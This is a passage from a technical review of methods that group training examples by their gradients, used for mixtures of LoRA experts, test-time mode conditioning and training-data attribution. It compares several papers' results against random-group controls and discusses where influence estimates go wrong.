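| Random groups, equal weights | 20.30 | 26.87 | 31.14 |
| Gradient clusters, equal weights | 20.16 | 26.48 | 30.83 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 19.46 | 26.94 | 30.63 |
| Four adapters, each on all the data | 19.55 | 27.06 | not tested |

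At rank 8, ELREA gained 1.80 points on maths and random groups gained 1.69. The difference of 0.11 points is about four of the 3,278 test questions. At rank 64, random groups gained about half as much as ELREA, which led them by about 15 questions. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points. The error in the difference between two systems may be smaller because they answer the same questions, but a lead of four questions is still no evidence that ELREA's groups work better than random ones.

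ELREA beat random groups on all three averages, which is weak evidence of a real effect. But the individual maths results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that gradient clusters consistently outperform random ones. Across four problem sets at two ranks, ELREA scored higher than random groups in four of the eight comparisons, lower in three and the same in one.

With equal weights, gradient clusters scored below random groups on all three averages. This makes sense if the clusters produce specialists. An expert specialized in one kind of question is likely to do worse on other kinds, so equal weights let unsuitable experts interfere. Random experts are all about equally suitable, so equal weights don't hurt them. Weighting by gradient similarity raised the gradient clusters' scores by between 0.25 and 0.85 points.

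Adapters trained separately on each maths dataset, and used only for test questions from that dataset, scored 19.01% at rank 8 and 26.24% at rank 64. A single adapter scored 0.40 points lower at rank 8 and 0.15 points higher at rank 64. Splitting related maths data therefore brought no consistent benefit, even with known labels and perfect routing. The four datasets probably have enough in common that training on each one helps with the others.

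The gains were smaller on Gemma2-9b, a stronger model. ELREA raised its maths accuracy from 58.11% to 58.60% at rank 8, and from 61.17% to 61.38% at rank 64. Li and colleagues suggest that specialised adapters help less when the model is already good at the task. They didn't test random groups on this model. If random groups again produced at least half of the gain, the effect of grouping by gradient would be too small for this test to detect.

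### GradientSpace compared with random groups

Sridharan and colleagues found much larger differences. These are their accuracies, in per cent, for Llama-2-7B on Data Mix (their mixture of finance questions, children's stories, programming and maths) and the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

| Method | Data Mix | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.4 | 40.6 | 18.8 |
| One adapter on all the data | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
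| Random groups | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| ELREA | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| GradientSpace | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

GradientSpace also came first on all three datasets with Llama-3.2-1B. On MATH it scored 28.9%, compared with 22.2% for ELREA. These figures follow the paper's results table, but its text attributes them to Llama-2 and swaps the two methods.

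The random groups and the embedding clusters both used the same kind of router as GradientSpace, so the comparison with embeddings is a fairly direct test of the grouping. Grouping by gradients beat grouping by embeddings by 5.8 points on Data Mix, 1.6 on GSM8K and 13.9 on MATH. The embedding baseline always had five clusters, while GradientSpace had seven on Data Mix and about five on MATH, where the gap was largest.

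There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. In this table, ELREA beats a single adapter on MATH by 13.4 points, but in Li and colleagues' experiments the difference was −0.1 points at rank 8 and 1.7 at rank 64. The models differ, but a discrepancy this large suggests that the training settings also matter a great deal, perhaps because the single adapter had not trained for long enough. Also, a quarter of Data Mix is children's stories, which have no correct answer, and Sridharan and colleagues don't explain how they scored them.

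### Why random groups did well with one method and badly with the other

Adapters trained on random groups beat a single adapter by 1.69 points in ELREA at rank 8, but scored 9.8 points below one in GradientSpace on Data Mix. Neither team investigated why, so the explanation below is an interpretation based on how the two systems work.

One likely reason is that ELREA's control averages its experts while GradientSpace's control uses only one. Suppose every expert's score for a token is the correct score plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Averaging nine experts reduces the variance of the error to 1/9. Real experts share some errors, so the reduction is smaller, but averaging out errors is the usual reason combining models helps. A single random expert doesn't get this benefit, and the router can't help because nothing in a question's text indicates which random group it would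 belong to.

The starting adapter probably matters as well. Every expert in ELREA starts from an adapter trained on all the data, so training on a random group only repeats examples from that earlier training. GradientSpace's experts start from an adapter trained on 5% of the data. If the random experts do too, each has little training data beyond its own group. On Data Mix, seven equal random groups would contain about 1,700 examples each, with only about 430 from each source. A gradient cluster that matched the finance source would contain most of that source's 3,000 examples, and the router would send finance questions to the expert trained on that cluster.

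Random groups would have this disadvantage even if no two gradients conflicted. Any grouping that keeps similar questions together avoids it, as the embedding clusters did. GradientSpace's 20.8-point lead over random groups on Data Mix therefore overstates what the gradients contribute. Its 11.0-point lead over a single adapter better measures the whole method, and its 5.8-point lead over embedding clusters better measures the grouping.

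However, having less data can't easily explain the result on GSM8K, where the random experts scored 5.2 points below the model with no fine-tuning. With five groups, each expert would have trained on about 1,500 problems of the same kind as the test. Training on all the problems helped, so training on a fifth of them should have helped at least a little. The learning rate or the number of epochs may not have suited small groups, which would make the control weaker than it should be.

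An experiment could settle this by training experts on random groups and on gradient clusters, starting from each of the two adapters, and testing both a single expert and an average of the experts. If the random groups caught up with the clusters when training started from the full-data adapter, the amount of data would be the main explanation. If they caught up only when the experts were averaged, the main explanation would be ensembling.

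### The argument from gradient variance

Sridharan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect gains. They define the variance of a dataset as the average squared distance between its gradients and their centroid. When the variance is high, the gradient of a small batch is an unreliable estimate of the full dataset's gradient, which slows training. They argue that clustering reduces the variance of the data each expert trains on.

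The argument relies on the law of total variance:

variance of the dataset = average variance within clusters + variance of the centroids

Both terms on the right weight each cluster by its size. The second term can't be negative, so the weighted average variance within clusters can't exceed the variance of the dataset. An individual cluster can still have a variance at least as high as the dataset's, like the leftover group of ten unrelated gradients in the earlier example. This can happen even when a cluster's gradients all point in exactly the same direction.

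In a dataset with 98 gradients at (1, 0), one at (0, 8) and one at (0, 12), clustering by cosine with K = 2 separates the 98 from the other two. The centroid of the small cluster is (0, 10), and both members are at a distance of 2 from it, so the variance is 4. The full dataset has its centroid at (0.98, 0.2) and a variance of 2.06. The average variance within clusters is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, consistent with the law of total variance. But the expert for the small cluster trains with almost twice the variance of the full dataset. This happens because length affects variance but not cosine. Scaling all the gradients to length 1 would solve the problem here, though not in the earlier example, where they already had that length.

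Sridharan and colleagues use the lower average variance to derive a bound on how close training gets to a point where the gradient is zero. One part of the bound shrinks as training continues and the other is proportional to the variance, so a lower variance gives a better bound. However, the bound for an expert covers only the loss on its own cluster, while the bound for a single adapter covers the loss on all the data, so a lower value doesn't mean better accuracy on the whole task.

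If every example had its own cluster, every variance would be zero and the bound would be as good as possible, but each expert would have been trained on only one example. Accuracy on new questions also depends on how much data each expert has and whether the router picks a suitable expert.

The results for random groups contradict the theory that variance determines performance. Dividing data at random leaves each group with about the same variance as the whole dataset, so if the theory were right, random groups would do about as well as a single adapter. On Data Mix, they scored 38.3%, while the single adapter scored 48.1%.

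### Dividing attempts among groups

When a program can check each answer, a language model can be allowed many attempts at the same problem. The usual measure is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Extra attempts help little if the model keeps repeating a failed approach. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* proposes training the model separately on each type of solution, or mode, and then dividing the attempts equally among the modes.

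If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With two modes that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and half of the attempts for each, the formula becomes:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) × (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

Suppose one mode succeeds 40% of the time on a particular problem and the other never does. With four attempts, the results are:

| How the model chooses a mode | Chance of at least one success |
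|---|---|
| Two attempts with each | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 |
| At random for each attempt | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 |
| At random once, then the same mode for all four | (0.87 + 0) / 2 = 0.44 |
| Always the better mode | 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87 |

Dividing the attempts between the modes beats both kinds of random choice, but it loses to a model that picks the better mode for the problem often enough. The proof assumes that the model uses both modes equally often on average, whichever one is better. In this example, ordinary sampling does better if the model uses the better mode for more than about 56% of its attempts. Mode-Conditioning is therefore most useful when the model's preference for a mode doesn't depend on the problem.

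In Countdown, the arithmetic task with two search strategies, the researchers found that after standard training the model used mostly one strategy on many problems, even when the training data contained equal numbers of solutions from each. Dividing the attempts equally raised Pass@1024 by up to 8% on ordinary problems and up to 20% on problems that only one of the strategies can normally solve.

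One way to train the modes is to train a separate model on each group of solutions. The other is to train a single model with a different label in front of the input for each group, then use the labels to request a mode. Separate models did better on Countdown, but labels generally did better on maths, where the modes were the styles of two teacher models. The researchers attribute this to knowledge shared between different ways of solving maths problems, which separate models can't pool. That explanation would also fit Li and colleagues' results with a separate adapter for each maths dataset.

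Neither method needs a router, but both require each training example to be assigned to a group. Where no labels exist, the researchers use gradient clusters as the groups. On NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems and solutions with no obvious modes, training on gradient clusters improved Pass@k by up to 10% over standard training, and it helped at every size of Qwen2.5 they tested.

The NuminaMath experiment compares gradient clusters only with standard training. The researchers tested random groups on Countdown, and these sometimes beat standard training but never beat groups based on the search strategy. Part of the 10% gain could come from having several models or labels, regardless of what the groups contain. Testing random groups on NuminaMath would show how much, and testing groups based on solution length would show whether the gradients add anything beyond a measure that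 takes much less compute.

### Grouped adapters for video

G3-LoRA groups whole categories of training videos, using gradients without the direction they all share. Song and colleagues train one rank-8 expert on each of five groups and then merge the experts into a single adapter, so answering needs neither a router nor extra passes. They compared several ways of dividing the 17 categories, all with the same training and merging procedure:

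| Training | Average score | Largest fall in any category |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.07 | – |
| One adapter on all the data | 46.99 | 8.00 |
| Random groups, first set | 46.38 | 8.21 |
| Random groups, second set | 45.82 | 16.00 |
| The benchmark's own categories | 47.20 | not reported |
| Groups from the original gradients | 47.35 | not reported |
| G3-LoRA | 48.18 | 4.52 |
| G3-LoRA with distillation | 49.91 | 3.97 |

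G3-LoRA had the highest average score of the merged adapters, but the 95% interval for its gain over no fine-tuning includes zero. Each category's score came from only 25 prompts with two videos each.

The random groups are also a weaker control than they seem. They match G3-LoRA's groups in number but not in size. The second random set has groups of 8, 4, 2, 2 and 1 categories, while G3-LoRA's groups have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. This set is also unlikely to be truly random, because its group of eight contains exactly the same categories as two of G3-LoRA's groups combined. Three pairs of G3-LoRA's groups add up to eight categories, so a random draw of eight has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of matching one of those pairs. The set's low score may come from its uneven group sizes, and many random sets with the same group sizes as G3-LoRA's would make a better comparison.

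The separate experts' scores raise another doubt. Each expert should at least beat the original model on the categories it was trained on, but the experts did so in only six of the 17 categories and did worse in the other 11. Two of the gains were very large, with consistency between camera angles rising from 43.0 to 73.6 and mechanics from 56.5 to 72.9. The merged adapter scored lower than the experts in those six categories but higher in the other 11, where it made up some of the loss.

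To recover what merging lost, Song and colleagues used distillation, which trains the merged adapter to imitate the experts. The merged adapter starts generating a video, the expert for that category makes a prediction from the same half-finished video, and training moves the adapter's prediction towards the expert's. This raised the average by 1.73 points, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 3.05, but the mechanics score recovered only 0.71 of the 15.14 points it had lost. Distillation took about 205 GPU-hours. Song and colleagues didn't apply it to the other groupings, so the score of 49.91 isn't evidence for grouping by gradient.

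On a second video model, CogVideoX-2B, a single adapter lowered the average from 39.87 to 27.95, while G3-LoRA raised it to 40.99. Most of G3-LoRA's 13-point advantage therefore came from avoiding that drop, which may have little to do with which categories share a group. Each expert takes only a fraction of the training steps, and merging averages the experts' changes instead of adding them up, so the merged adapter may stay closer to the original model. Random groups would have the same protection, but this experiment didn't include them.

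A separate evaluation also found that G3-LoRA improved quality on the first model. Training used scores from a vision-language model, so the adapters could have learned to raise those scores without improving the videos. Song and colleagues therefore also measured quality with VideoScore, an automatic measure trained on human ratings, and G3-LoRA raised the average score from 2.91 to 3.08. They made this comparison only between G3-LoRA and the original model, so the result supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the grouping.

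### Merging, ensembling or routing

ELREA combines its experts' outputs, G3-LoRA merges their weights, and GradientSpace chooses one expert for each question. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compares such approaches under the same conditions. It uses ten experts for Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and measures the average loss on 256 language tasks without giving the system task labels.

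The ten groups came from an earlier project that trained one adapter on each task and clustered the tasks by the similarity of the adapters' weights. An adapter's weights are the result of all its training steps, so this method is related to gradient clustering, but it groups whole tasks rather than single examples.

Routing worked best, followed by ensembling and then merging. But merging all ten experts with equal weights still beat one adapter trained on all 256 tasks. The router works inside the model, where it mixes the experts' weights differently at every layer and for each input. It needs only one pass through the model, but the number of routing parameters grows with the number of experts and can exceed the number of parameters in the adapters.

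Li and colleagues also found little benefit from merging adapters. When they used ELREA's experts and weights but combined the adapters inside the model, maths accuracy at rank 8 was 18.7% to 18.8%, close to the 18.61% of a single adapter. Combining the final outputs gave 20.41%. Sridharan and colleagues' merged adapter scored below a single adapter on all three datasets with Llama-2-7B.

Merging LoRA adapters by averaging their factors B and A separately is risky because each adapter changes a weight by the product BA, and averaging the factors is not the same as averaging the products. For example, if one adapter has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1, both add 1 to the weight, but their averaged factors are 0 and 0, so the merged adapter changes nothing. Song and colleagues avoid this by averaging the products and then factorising the result. Lotfi and colleagues found little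 difference between the two approaches, probably because all their adapters started from the same values.

Trained routers gave different results in the two studies. Lotfi and colleagues' best system used one, but Li and colleagues' trained router scored 17.99% on maths at rank 8, worse than a single adapter. Li and colleagues suspect that a router at every layer is too complex to train well. They trained theirs for one epoch, while Lotfi and colleagues trained theirs for five, so more training might have helped.

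A good router also reduces the need to combine several experts. When Lotfi and colleagues limited their trained router to a single expert, the loss was only 0.013 higher than with four. With Arrow, a routing rule that requires no training, the difference was 0.303. An equal-weight ensemble of all ten experts had a loss of 0.990. Router quality may explain why GradientSpace does well with one expert while ELREA improves with every expert it adds. GradientSpace trains its router on the cluster assignments, whereas ELREA uses an untrained rule based on noisy cosines. ELREA might also improve if it averaged the experts' probabilities instead of their raw output scores, as this worked better for Lotfi and colleagues.

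### Grouping the parts of an adapter

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, also use gradient clusters to reduce interference, but they cluster the parts of the adapters instead of the training examples. They observed that different tasks use many of the same parameters, so tasks still compete for those parameters even when each has its own expert.

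Their method, BADIT, first applies SVD to each of the model's weight matrices. The main directions become the starting values of K experts of rank r, and the rest of the matrix stays frozen. Each expert is a sum of r components, and a component consists of one column of one LoRA matrix and one row of the other. During training, BADIT repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the r × K components and scale it to length 1.
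2. Group the components with spherical k-means.
3. Replace the centroids with the nearest set of directions that are all perpendicular to each other.
4. Assign exactly r components to each direction, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Repeat from the new centroids until the groups stop changing, for at most ten rounds.

The groups become the new experts. Regrouping doesn't change the model's output at that moment, but it affects later training because the components of an expert share one adjustable weight. Every expert still trains on all the examples, so regrouping doesn't reduce the data for any of them.

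On 15 language tasks and six models, BADIT scored an average of 2.1 ROUGE points higher than GainLoRA, an earlier method for reducing interference, when all the tasks were trained together. It scored 2.7 points higher when the tasks were trained one after another. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the regrouping, scores with all the tasks together fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points on the three models they tested. BADIT took 22% longer to train than an ordinary mixture of LoRA experts, and regrouping took up nearly all of the extra time.

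As intended, regrouping brought the gradients of components in the same expert closer together, to about 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), compared with about 80° in the ordinary mixture. But the ablation compares regrouping by gradient with no regrouping. Shuffling the components among the experts at random would also change which ones share a weight, so without that control it is unclear how much of the last point or so of improvement depends on the gradients.

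## Tracing a model's behaviour to groups of training examples

Gradient groups can also help explain the behaviour of a trained model. If a fine-tuned model asks for clarification too often, for example, an auditor may want to know which training data caused it. Most data attribution methods score each training example separately. But a habit like this probably comes from hundreds of similar examples, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Scoring whole groups avoids this problem if a group's score is a good estimate of the effect of removing that group.

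### Influence functions and curvature

TracIn adds up estimated effects along the training run. Influence functions instead estimate how the loss on a test example t would change if someone removed training example i and trained the model again:

influence of i on t = g_tᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

H is the curvature matrix of the average training loss. With N training examples, removing example i shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹ gᵢ / N, so the loss on t changes by about the influence divided by N. A positive influence means i helped lower the loss on t.

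Accounting for curvature can reverse whether one example appears to help or hurt another. In the earlier example, A = (3, 1) and D = (−2, 3) have a dot product of −3, so a training step on A raises the loss on D. But if the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the influence is −6/4 + 3/1 = 1.5, so A helps D in the long run. The two examples conflict only over the first parameter, which the rest of the training data constrains more tightly than the second.

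In neural networks H often has no inverse, so practical methods add a constant, called damping, to every curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that very heavy damping gives the same ranking as plain gradient similarity. In the example, the influence falls to zero when the constant is 2 and is negative above that, so whether A seems to help D depends on the constant the analyst chooses. Some correction for curvature still seems worthwhile. *Under the Influence* compared three methods on small language models, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the worst at finding the relevant training sentences.

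The influence of a group of m examples is the sum of its members' influences:

influence of the group on t = g_tᵀ H⁻¹ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m)

### Effects that the sum leaves out

Suppose four training examples have influences of 3, 2, −2 and −3 on a test example. Their sum is zero, as it is for four examples that each have zero influence. By this estimate, removing all four examples changes nothing in either case, but removing only two from the first group could change the test loss considerably. The two groups differ in variance, which is (9 + 4 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 6.5 for the first, or 3.25 when halved, and zero for the second.

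Examples in a gradient cluster are less likely to cancel each other out, because their gradients point in similar directions. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) examined the highest-scoring groups of 64 examples. Random groups contained roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative scores, while the gradient cluster contained only examples with positive scores.

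Gradient clusters have a different problem, which is that their members overlap. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, account for this with a second term:

change in the loss on t ≈ (1/N) g_tᵀ u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_t u

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹ gᵢ over the removed group, and H_t is the curvature of the loss on t. The second term is a sum over all pairs of members, and a pair usually adds a positive amount if both examples shift the parameters in similar ways.

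Suppose the first term is 0.1 for each example, and each ordered pair of near-copies, including an example paired with itself, adds 0.005. Removing one example raises the loss by 0.105. Removing ten near-copies involves 100 pairs, so the loss rises by 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the plain sum gives 1.0. If each first term were −0.1, meaning the examples were harmful, removing all ten would lower the loss by 0.5 instead of the predicted 1.0. For a tight cluster, the sum therefore underestimates the rise in loss from removing helpful data and overestimates the fall from removing harmful data.

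Heo and colleagues tested this by retraining small models, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 image classifier, without groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between the plain sum and the actual change ranged from strong to nearly zero across six combinations of model and dataset. Adding the second term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. They did not run this retraining test on a large language model. When they used the plain sum to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's average score on seven tasks was 57.3, compared with 63.0 for randomly chosen data and 66.9 when they added the second term.

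Another error arises because H still includes the curvature of the removed examples. Suppose ten examples each contribute a curvature of 1 to a model with one parameter. Removing three of them reduces the total curvature from 10 to 7, so the parameter moves by the sum of the removed gradients divided by 7. The ordinary estimate divides by 10, so it predicts only 70% of the shift. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals even for logistic regression, especially when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Fine-tuning is usually well within that range, with millions of adapter parameters and often only thousands of examples.

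### The group estimate as a centroid

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, give a geometric account of what the sum keeps and what it loses. For each member i of a group of m examples, imagine a group that consists of m copies of i. Removing those copies would move the parameters from their trained values θ₀ to about:

pᵢ = θ₀ + (m/N) H⁻¹ gᵢ

The average of the m points is θ₀ + (1/N) H⁻¹ (g₁ + … + g_m), which is the ordinary estimate for the whole group. This estimate does not reflect how widely the points are spread.

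Choi and colleagues measure the spread with the divergence ½ (a − b)ᵀ H (a − b) between two sets of parameters a and b, which gives more weight to differences along steep directions. This is a Bregman divergence, one of a family of distance-like measures for which the mean is the best single representative of a set of points. Choi and colleagues proved that minimising the simplified objective behind the group estimate is equivalent to finding the point with the lowest average divergence from the points p₁, …, p_m. The average divergence at that point is called the Bregman information. If only the effect on one test example matters, it reduces to half the variance of the members' influences, which is 3.25 for the group with influences of 3, 2, −2 and −3.

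A large spread suggests that the group estimate may be inaccurate. Choi and colleagues removed random groups containing 1% of the training data and compared each group's spread with the squared error of its estimate. The median rank correlation was 0.87 for logistic regression on Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), 0.70 for a small network on handwritten digits and 0.53 for a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they removed half the data, the median correlation was below 0.15 for all three models. The spread is therefore most useful as a warning for small groups, but even there it isn't an upper limit on the error.

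### Weighting the clusters within a group

The same geometry suggests a way to improve the estimate. Choi and colleagues divide the removed group into clusters and calculate the parameter shift for each one. These shifts add up to the ordinary estimate however the group is divided. They then give each shift its own weight:

new parameters = θ₀ + w₁ × shift₁ + w₂ × shift₂

The objective used to choose the weights no longer includes the removed examples' curvature. If three of ten equal examples are removed, a single weight of 10/7 (about 1.43) would correct the whole error. Two weights are useful when the removal takes away more curvature in one direction than in another.

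The table gives the median R², which measures how closely the predicted changes in loss match the reference values, where 1 is an exact match.

| Model and data | Share removed | Plain sum | One weight | Two clusters, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

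On Dogfish, about two thirds of the gain came from using two clusters. On CIFAR-10, most of it came from rescaling the whole estimate, which requires no clustering. The plain sum already ranked the groups nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.984 on Dogfish, compared with 0.989 for two clusters. The weights therefore matter mainly for estimating the size of an effect.

Forming the clusters did not require curvature. Ordinary k-means on the raw gradients gave the same R² to three decimal places on Dogfish and the digits. For groups with 1% of the digits, clustering took 0.28 seconds instead of 59.4. Calculating the shifts and weights still requires curvature, so the whole procedure speeds up by much less.

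The clusters can be very uneven. One removed group of 6,000 digits split into clusters of 5,997 and 3, whose effects on the ten digit classes were partly opposed (a cosine of −0.46). K-means used the gradients at their original lengths, so the three examples probably had unusually long gradients. Across all 100 groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636, so even a small cluster can matter in an audit.

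These results come from small models and random groups, which are easier to estimate than the tight groups that Heo and colleagues tested. Choi and colleagues calculated the reference values without retraining, by removing the group's loss from an objective that penalises changes to the model's outputs and parameters. The penalties keep the model close to its current state, whereas retraining from scratch could take it much further away.

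Agreement with real training is far weaker for language models. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters on many subsets of data and checked how well attribution methods predicted the resulting losses. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, sums of curvature-corrected gradient scores averaged 18.5 over four datasets, compared with 16.2 for LESS and 11.3 for TracIn. Training noise lowers the best possible score, but these sums still leave most of the variation between subsets unexplained.

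Their own method, AirRep, scored 26.2. It replaces gradients with a text encoder trained on the results of 10,000 such fine-tuning runs. It also replaces the plain sum with a weighted average that gives more weight to examples strongly related to the test example, whether they help or hurt. Since AirRep differs from the gradient methods in both respects, its lead doesn't show how much accuracy the plain sum loses.

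### Using groups to save computation

Groups can also make attribution faster. The influence of a group depends only on the sum of its members' gradients, which a single batched pass through the model can compute. Ley and colleagues' method, Generalized Group Data Attribution, therefore computes one gradient per group instead of one per example, and runs roughly 10 to 50 times faster.

This saving would disappear if grouping the examples required a full gradient for each one. Ley and colleagues avoid this by clustering the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs of the model's last hidden layer, which have far fewer dimensions than parameter gradients. They compared these clusters with random groups and with clusters of the raw inputs or the model's internal representations. The gradient clusters were best at identifying the examples whose removal lowered accuracy most after retraining.

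In exchange for the speed, the method can no longer tell members of the same group apart. Ley and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the training data and checked how quickly an inspector would find the errors by starting with the lowest-scoring groups. In this table, 0.5 is what random checking would achieve and higher is better:

| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
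|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| Question-answer pairs, influence function | 0.667 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |

Groups of 16 took about a tenth of the time and lost no accuracy in these three cases, though some other combinations of data and method lost accuracy at that size. With groups of 256, two of the three searches were barely better than random. A few mislabelled examples have little effect on the total for a group of 256, and even when an inspector opens the right group, most of its examples are correctly labelled.

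Large groups did better when the aim was to discard unimportant data. When Ley and colleagues removed the half of CIFAR-10 scored least important, accuracy was 90.7% with groups of 1,024 examples and 84.4% with individual scores. But part of that lead may come from individual scores working badly for this purpose. On a credit dataset with two classes, removing three quarters of the data by individual score left accuracy at 42.5% to 47.9%, worse than guessing. A comparison with random removal would show whether grouping identifies data the model doesn't need.

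Clustering can also reduce the cost of the inverse curvature, which is the slow step when an analyst wants to score many different subsets. Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, cluster the training gradients once and calculate r_c = H⁻¹ ḡ_c for each cluster c, where ḡ_c is the cluster's centroid. For any subset, they then count how many members fall in each cluster:

parameter shift for the subset ≈ (1/N) (n₁ r₁ + n₂ r₂ + … + n_C r_C)

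A subset with 30 examples from the first cluster and 10 from the second gets a score of (30 r₁ + 10 r₂) / N, without a new curvature calculation. Scoring 150 subsets of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 5.4 hours instead of 75. The rank correlation, apparently with the ordinary influence estimates, was 0.75, and it rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters. For two smaller networks, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.99. Using more clusters reduces the error from treating all members of a cluster alike, but preparation takes longer.

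The summary of *Clustered Influence Functions* lists detecting poisoned examples among the method's uses. This would work only if the poisoned examples formed clusters of their own. A single poisoned example in a large cluster gets the same response as its harmless neighbours, so the estimate doesn't show its individual effect.

### Grouping errors by their cause in the training data

An auditor can also cluster a model's mistakes and trace each cluster back to the training data. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called InfEmbed. It gives every example a vector of about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two vectors approximates one example's influence on the other. The training data influences test examples with similar vectors in similar ways, so k-means on the vectors tends to group mistakes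 that have the same cause. For each group, InfEmbed then lists the training examples that most hurt the model's performance on it, called the group's opponents.

In one test, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues added a visible marker to every training X-ray of one age group. The model learned to rely on the marker and failed on test X-rays of that age group, which didn't have it. InfEmbed put these failures in the same group, and about 80% of their opponents (the training examples that made the predictions worse) were X-rays with the marker. This is useful evidence, because training images of the same age group should normally help. But the marker and the age group always occurred together in training, so a person still had to look at the images to identify the marker as the problem.

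The method also grouped errors that people would be unlikely to connect. One group of ImageNet mistakes contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, and its strongest opponents were images with clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes. On a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted faults, InfEmbed found the affected examples more accurately than the previous best method in eight of nine settings. However, it can only find kinds of error that occur in the test data.

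The groups also depend partly on the form of the output. If the method uses only gradients from the last layer, the dot product of two of them is the similarity of the inputs' internal representations multiplied by the similarity of their prediction errors. Examples with the same correct label and the same wrong prediction therefore tend to end up in the same group, even if the model got them wrong for different reasons.

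### Finding behaviours without a query

All of these methods require the auditor to specify a behaviour or a set of test examples first. Gradient Atoms, which Rosser introduced in March 2026, instead looks for directions that many training gradients share. The auditor then has to work out which behaviours those directions correspond to.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, computed a gradient for each pair, compressed it with EKFAC and scaled it to length 1. Sparse dictionary learning then represents each gradient as a weighted sum of 500 directions, called atoms:

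gradient i ≈ wᵢ₁ d₁ + wᵢ₂ d₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀₀ d₅₀₀

The atoms d are the same for all documents, while the weights w differ from one document to the next. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the atoms, to minimise the total over all documents of:

½ × (squared length of the error) + penalty × (|wᵢ₁| + |wᵢ₂| + … + |wᵢ₅₀₀|)

The penalty makes most of the weights exactly zero. Suppose a gradient has dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 with three perpendicular atoms of length 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the best weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The penalty subtracts 0.1 from each dot product and sets any negative result to zero. A document therefore belongs only to the groups whose atoms match its gradient well enough.

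| Penalty | Documents per atom (median) | Atoms with coherence above 0.5 | Atoms with coherence above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,500 | 3 | about 20 |
| 0.1 | about 100 | 5 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.01, a typical atom is active in half the documents, which is too broad to be useful. At 1.0, every weight is zero, because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1. Rosser chose 0.1, which gives each document about ten atoms on average.

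Rosser measured each atom's coherence on the 20 documents in which it is most active. Of the 500 atoms, 457 had a coherence below 0.1, and Rosser considers most of these noise or overly broad mixtures. Measuring coherence on random sets of 20 documents would show whether 0.1 is a sensible cutoff.

An auditor would still have far less to read, with 43 candidate groups instead of 5,000 documents. The candidates aren't all distinct behaviours, though. Among the 50 most coherent atoms, three were about correcting grammar and five about writing code. These may be real subtypes, such as different programming languages, or the algorithm may have split one group arbitrarily.

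### What the steering tests prove

To test whether the atoms affect behaviour, Rosser converted five of them back into changes to the adapter's weights:

new weights = old weights ± strength × atom

The sign that the algorithm gives an atom is arbitrary, so Rosser tried both directions, each at five strengths. Every atom had its own 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and 40 were neutral. A simple pattern search then counted the answers that showed the behaviour. For example, an answer counted as a bulleted list if at least two of its lines began with a bullet mark. The table shows the highest and lowest rates among the ten steered versions of each atom:

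| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing a code block | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
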